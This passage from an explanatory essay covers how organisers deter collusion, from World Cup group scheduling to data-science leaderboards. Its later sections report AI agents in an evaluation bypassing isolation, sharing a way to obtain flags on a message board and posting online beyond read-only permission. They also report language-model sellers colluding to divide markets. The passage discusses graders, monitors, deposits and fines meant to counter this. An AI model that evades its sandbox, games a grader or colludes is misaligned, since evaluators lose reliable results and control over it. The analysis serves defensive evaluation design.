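Independent evidence can rule out innocent explanations that more results of the same kind cannot. For example, two accounts may submit similar predictions because their owners copied the same public program, but messages showing that one owner sent the other a private file would rule this out. Payments and login records can also provide independent evidence. Such evidence is most useful when it would be unlikely to exist if the contestants were innocent, and when the person who found it did not know which contestants the detection program had flagged.

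Publishing a list of suspects before an investigator has such evidence can seriously harm innocent people. In July 2026, the ethics commission of the international chess federation (FIDE) ruled on public suspicions of cheating in a case involving the grandmaster Vladimir Kramnik. It concluded that publicly linking identifiable players to such suspicions without enough institutional verification had caused them unjustified reputational and psychological harm (FIDE, 2026). The commission said accusers should use the federation's confidential procedures and support their allegations with appropriate evidence.

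## How collusion is deterred

An organiser can deter collusion by removing any one of its requirements: the joint gain, the means of coordinating, the reason to keep the bargain, or the chance of going undetected. Removing the gain works best where possible, because the organiser then doesn't have to catch anyone. Every remedy has drawbacks, though, and honest contestants usually bear some of them.

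### Timetables that leave less to gain

After the 1982 match between West Germany and Austria, FIFA began scheduling the last two matches in each football World Cup group at the same time. It did so again in 2026 (*Why Final World Cup Group Matches Are Played Simultaneously*, 2026). In *Fixing Match-Fixing*, Chater, Arrondel and colleagues (2018) simulated 15,000 groups for each of several timetables to see how often two teams could still collude. They counted a last-round match as collusive if both teams still had something at stake and some result would give both their best chance of qualifying. When the top two teams in a group of four qualified, the only such result was a draw. Arranging a narrow win, as in 1982, had become too risky because neither team knew how the other match would end.

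The share of last-round matches that are collusive also depends on which teams are chosen to play each other in that round. The table gives this share, with the teams numbered from strongest (1) to weakest (4).

| Last-round matches | Top two qualify | Top two and the eight best third-placed teams qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 v 4 and 2 v 3 | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| 1 v 3 and 2 v 4 | 1.3% | 6.8% |
| 1 v 2 and 3 v 4 | 1.8% | 2.8% |

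The best timetable when only two teams qualify is the worst when third place may be enough. With two qualifying places, the danger is a last match between the two strongest teams, who have both already collected points from weaker opponents. If a third-placed team may also qualify, the danger is a last match between the two middle teams, because each has beaten the weakest team and lost to the strongest, and a draw suits both. The right-hand column is a worst case because it describes the last group to play, whose teams already know the final results of the third-placed teams in the other groups.

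Fixing the timetable in advance costs an organiser almost nothing, but it may do little to deter collusion. *On head-to-head results as tie-breaker and consequent opportunities for collusion* found that in the 2024 European Championship, which also let some third-placed teams through, the best fixed timetable hardly reduced the risk compared with a random one. That tournament ranked tied teams by the results of the matches between them, a rule that makes collusion much more likely in groups of four.

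### The 48-team World Cup

FIFA decided in 2017 that the 2026 World Cup would have 48 teams in 16 groups of three, with two qualifying from each. One team in each group would sit out the last match, and the other two would know which results would eliminate it. Chater and colleagues estimated that 2.7% of last matches would be collusive if the strongest team sat out, and 8.2% if the middle team did.

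*Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments* (Csató and Gyimesi, 2026) summarises other work on this plan. Guyon (2020) also found that the strongest team should play first, but judged the remaining risk unacceptable and showed that forbidding draws would not remove it. Stronka (2024) proposed breaking ties at random and deciding the order of matches as the group progressed, which cut the expected number of collusive matches from 5.5 to 0.26. Chater's percentages imply only about 0.4 to 1.3 such matches across 16 groups, so the two sets of figures evidently measure different things. *A new competition format to avoid collusion in three-team sports tournaments* (Troyano, 2023) found that leaving the order of matches open would make groups of three about as safe as the traditional groups of four, but teams and ticket holders would learn late who plays when.

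FIFA instead switched to 12 groups of four, with the eight best third-placed teams also qualifying. To assess this format, Csató and Gyimesi compared what each team could gain by attacking with what it could lose, measured by how much a win would raise its chance of qualifying compared with a 0–0 draw and how much a defeat would lower it. Before Argentina played Poland in 2022, for example, Argentina had about a 72% chance of qualifying with a goalless draw, 100% with a win and 0% with a defeat, so it could gain about 28 percentage points by attacking but lose about 72. Poland was safe with a draw and likely to go out if it lost, so both teams had reason to defend even though no result guaranteed that both would qualify.

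In simulations, the share of last-round matches in which both teams should defend rose from about 3.1% for the 2010–2022 World Cups to about 4.7% for 2026, which gives about a 70% chance of at least one such match among the 24. The share in which neither team had much at stake rose from under 20% to almost 40%. One benefit of the 2026 format was that matches in which both teams needed to attack became at least three times as common.

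FIFA could easily have avoided part of the damage. In 2026 it separated tied teams by head-to-head results before goal difference, and this change alone raised the share of matches with little at stake by 5.6 percentage points. Nee (2026) made the same complaint during the tournament in *The World Cup’s head-to-head tiebreaker has taken the sting out*.

The most suspicious match was Austria against Algeria on 27 June. Both had three points and needed only a draw, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Austria Draw with Algeria in World Cup Thriller* (2026). They drew 3–3 and both qualified, which eliminated Iran, a third-placed team in another group. Austria had come from the second pot of seeds and Algeria from the third, the pairing that Chater and colleagues had warned against for the last round. Simultaneous starts within the group could not help Iran, which had already played its last match.

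Khaberni (2026), a Jordanian news site, reported accusations that Austria and Algeria had arranged their 3–3 draw at the World Cup. The course of the match makes a firm agreement unlikely. AsiaOne's *Austria and Algeria draw 3-3 at World Cup* (2026) describes Algeria as apparently content at 2–2 in the closing minutes, but Algeria then scored in stoppage time and put Austria's place at risk. Haszán's *A vébé eddigi legbizarrabb meccse volt* (2026) reports that Austria equalised at the last moment and that the Algerians celebrated the goal they had just conceded. Both teams clearly liked the draw, but that does not show that they had agreed on it.

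One match is weak evidence about a format, but Csató and Gyimesi also cite Medina (2026), who found that teams draw more often when a draw benefits them. Medina suggests letting only the top two in each group qualify and sending the best eight group winners straight to the round of 16, while the other 16 qualifiers play for the remaining eight places. Third-placed teams would no longer have to wait on matches in other groups, but more teams would have nothing to play for by the last round of group matches. Organisers cannot entirely avoid this trade-off, because Vong (2017) proved that a tournament with several stages can always invite manipulation if more than one team advances from a group, and if only one advances, many teams are eliminated early.

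### Late draws and knockouts

To stop teams from losing on purpose, as the badminton pairs did in 2012, an organiser can draw the knockout bracket after the group stage, so that teams don't know whom they would face if they lost. Guyon has proposed letting the teams with the best group results choose their opponents, which rewards winning directly. Neither change would have affected Austria and Algeria, because both wanted to secure qualification rather than an easier opponent. A late draw also leaves teams and supporters little time to arrange travel.

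A knockout format stops opponents from colluding on a draw that suits them both, because only one of them can advance. Partners can still gain by throwing a match if they don't mind which of them wins. A 32-team knockout would also send half the teams home after one match and leave the organiser with 31 matches to sell, compared with 64 in the old World Cup format.

### Closing the channel

If an organiser can't remove the gain from collusion, it can make coordination harder. The screens used in top-level bridge could not stop the kind of signalling alleged in 2015, because the cards and other equipment remained in view. Playing on tablets would prevent players from signalling with the angle of a card, though they could still vary how long they take. An online bridge platform could show spectators all four hands only after a deal is over, so that a cheat could not use a second account to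 see them during play. In *Counter-Strike*, a broadcast delay of a few minutes would outlast most rounds, so any positions a viewer passed on would be out of date. Both measures would deprive fans of the live view.

Identity checks make it harder for one person to enter a contest several times. They would have caught the invented Romanian student in the prisoner's dilemma tournament, but not two real friends who share code. They also require contestants to give up some privacy and may exclude people who lack the right documents.

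Data-science organisers can protect test answers by running contestants' programs themselves on data that no contestant has seen. The winners of the PetFinder contest hid the answers inside their program, so this protection would not have been enough if the answers were already public on the pet-adoption site. The safest test data are therefore those created after the contest closes, such as next month's adoptions. Organisers then have to pay for computing, and contestants have to wait for their results.

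Organisers can also give less feedback, for example by rounding leaderboard scores. In the earlier example of a contestant probing for hidden answers, changing one prediction lowered the total squared error by 399. If the leaderboard reports a root-mean-square error of about 400 on 10,000 predictions, that change lowers the score by only 399/(2 × 10,000 × 400), or about 0.00005, which rounding to three decimal places would usually hide. Rounding slows this attack but does not stop it, because the contestant can make much larger changes. It also prevents honest contestants from seeing small improvements in their own scores.

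### Testing AI agents separately

For AI agents, the equivalent of an exam hall is a separate computing environment for each run, with no storage or network service that two runs can both write to. Partial separation also helps. In the earlier example, 100 agents each have a 1% chance of finding a flaw in the grading. If all of them can communicate in time, the expected number of false passes is about 63. Dividing them into ten sealed groups of ten lowers it to 100 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 10, and isolating every agent lowers it to 1. Running the groups one after another would also let the evaluator inspect the results and fix a flaw before the next group starts.

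Isolation works only as well as it is enforced. The ExploitGym agents bypassed their isolation, and the agents that posted on the German wiki apparently had permission only to read the internet. An evaluator can give agents a stored copy of the web pages they need, which leaves them nowhere to post, but this makes the test less like real work, where agents use live websites and talk to each other.

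Giving each agent a different version of the task makes a shared answer useless. Hacking contests can do this by giving each team its own flag. Separate flags would have helped less in the ExploitGym case, where agents with different tasks shared a method of getting the flag for any task. To prevent that, the scorer has to check how an agent obtained the flag as well as whether the flag is correct.

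Evaluators should also check that every task has a solution, ideally by having someone solve it first. The ExploitGym agents mostly discussed tasks that no model had solved, so removing the impossible ones might have kept most agents off the message board. Solving every task first takes expert labour and rules out tasks that nobody can yet solve, which are sometimes the ones evaluators most want. Evaluators who keep such tasks can credit well-supported reports that a task is impossible, and include enough solvable tasks to catch agents that give up too easily.

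Separating models during a test does not change what they have learned to do, so developers also need to find and remove training rewards for using forbidden channels, such as those that OpenAI discovered after the incident.

### Making partners unreliable

A bargain that depends on later repayment weakens if the partners seldom meet again. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a player who defects gains 2 at once and then loses 2 in every later meeting. If the player values each round at 0.8 times the one before, and the partners meet by chance, the bargain holds only if they expect to meet in at least one round in four. Random pairing in a large field can make meetings rarer than that. Random pairing works less well when others remember who kept their word, as in the groups that trade peer reviews.

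Contestants must also be more patient to sustain a coalition of everyone when there are more of them. Mixing different types of contestants sometimes helps. Language models that differed in patience raised prices less, and a model that refused to collude blocked most alliances. However, mixing models from different developers is not enough. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran simulated markets in which two language models acted as sellers and chose how much of two products to make. The sellers could collude by dividing the market so that each took one product. On a scale from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), pairs of different models averaged 3.2 and pairs of identical models averaged 3.0.

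An organiser can also pay a colluder to betray the others. Competition authorities do this by waiving fines for the first cartel member to confess. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a version for groups of AI agents and robots. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins, and the first colluder to report the others with valid evidence receives their deposits. With *n* colluders and a deposit of *H*, the reward is (*n* − 1)*H*, so larger groups are easier to break up. If each colluder would earn 6,000 from colluding, the deposit must exceed 6,000 to break up a pair but only 2,000 to break up a group of four.

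Liu and colleagues tested this with language models that competed for tasks worth 100 each. Without a deposit, every agent colluded. In the least random setting, a deposit of 1,000 stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro from colluding, while DeepSeek-V3.2 still colluded 63% of the time and needed a deposit of 2,000 to stop. In the most random setting, it took a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000 to bring every model's collusion rate close to zero. Letting colluders find out who had reported them raised DeepSeek's rate at a deposit of 1,000 from 63% to 85%.

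In a physical trial, two robot arms competed to pick up blocks while a robot car drove around them. One arm offered the car a share of its profit for blocking the other arm, and the car invited the arms to bid against each other. Once the researchers introduced the deposits and rewards, the models turned down collusion, and some looked for chances to report it.

The models' choices are the best evidence in the study. In the simulations of the whole system's performance, the researchers assigned one colluder to report the others, so the recovery they found does not show that a colluder would have chosen to report. Their formula for a safe deposit assumes that two colluders might take every task. For 1,000 tasks, it would require up to 50,000, far above the 2,000 they recommend. The smaller sum presumably sufficed because the simulated colluders gained much less than that.

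Rewards for reporting also invite false accusations. Liu and colleagues require an accuser to post a second deposit, which it loses if the report fails. An agent that falsely accuses four others gains 4*H* if it is believed and loses *H* if it is not, so lying is profitable on average if the organiser believes false reports more than one time in five. The scheme therefore relies on the organiser's ability to check evidence. Anonymity also fails in a coalition of two, because the partner who did not report knows who did. A reward does little to encourage reporting if nobody responds to reports, as in the Vending-Bench round where every report received the same automatic reply.

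### Making the penalty large enough

Let *p* be the chance of being caught, *F* the penalty and *g* the gain from colluding. A contestant who cares only about the expected result has no reason to collude if

*p* × *F* > *g*.

If the gain is 10,000 and the organiser catches one colluder in 20, *p* is 0.05 and the penalty must exceed 10,000/0.05, or 200,000. If the organiser also takes back the gain from those it catches, the penalty need only exceed 190,000. Catching half of all colluders would lower the required penalty to 20,000, even without taking back the gain.

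Most organisers cannot collect 200,000 from a student or an amateur, so they use bans instead. A ban takes away only what a contestant would otherwise have won, so six months without prizes is a serious loss to a top data scientist but no loss to someone who never wins. Heavier penalties can also make convictions harder to obtain, as in the bridge case at the Court of Arbitration for Sport, where the panel required greater certainty for more serious charges. If doubling the penalty *F* halves the probability of conviction *p*, the expected penalty does not change.

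Larger penalties also cost wrongly accused contestants more. If a test flags ten innocent contestants, a penalty of 200,000 each costs them 2 million in total, while a penalty of 20,000 each costs them 200,000. Improving detection is therefore better than raising penalties, as long as it does not flag many more innocent people.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether AI sellers respond to penalties or only need to be told the rules. They ran their two-product market 90 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the sellers had no rules against collusion. In the second, the prompt banned colluding and dividing the market. In the third, a program monitored the sellers' output and market shares and enforced published rules. It first warned a seller, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend it. Sellers that returned to competition could earn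 relief.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, though the average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the score for all six pairings of models.

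The size of the fines helps explain the result. Suppose that dividing the market raises a seller's profit per round from 100 to 120. A fine of 35% of that profit takes 42, so it deters the seller only if the chance of a fine is above 20/42, or 48%. A 100% fine takes 120, so it deters the seller if the chance is above 17%. The program watched every round, so it could catch sellers often. It issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and it acted in 81 of the 90 runs. The sellers therefore usually tested the rules before they complied, and in a quarter of runs they still colluded strongly.

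The experiment does not show how much of the improvement was real. The program looked for concentrated and specialised production, the same pattern the researchers used to measure collusion, so sellers may have learned to avoid that pattern rather than to compete. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that sellers could game fixed thresholds. The enforced rules also came with a notice every round about each seller's status, which the written ban did not. A fourth condition with notices but no fines would show whether sellers responded to the fines or to the notices.

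Fines worked in this market because the sellers were instructed to maximise profit. An agent taking a test has no money to lose and often no future after its run ends. The evaluator can fail it, but many of the ExploitGym agents believed they had already failed, so the threat no longer restrained them. A penalty that rises with each offence, or partial credit for stopping and reporting, would leave an agent with something to lose after its first mistake.

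A failing score can also influence later versions of a model if the developer uses it in training. This may make collusion rarer, but if the scorer catches only some of it, training may instead favour the kinds the scorer misses.

Penalties aimed at the developer fit the condition better, because a company still has a reputation and customers after the run ends. The organiser of a public benchmark could void all of a model's results if its agents share answers, which would give the developer a reason to prevent sharing. However, a company may then lose its place because of behaviour it neither intended nor knew about. When a developer tests its own models, as OpenAI did in July 2026, no outside organiser can void the results, so the developer has to decide whether to discard them.
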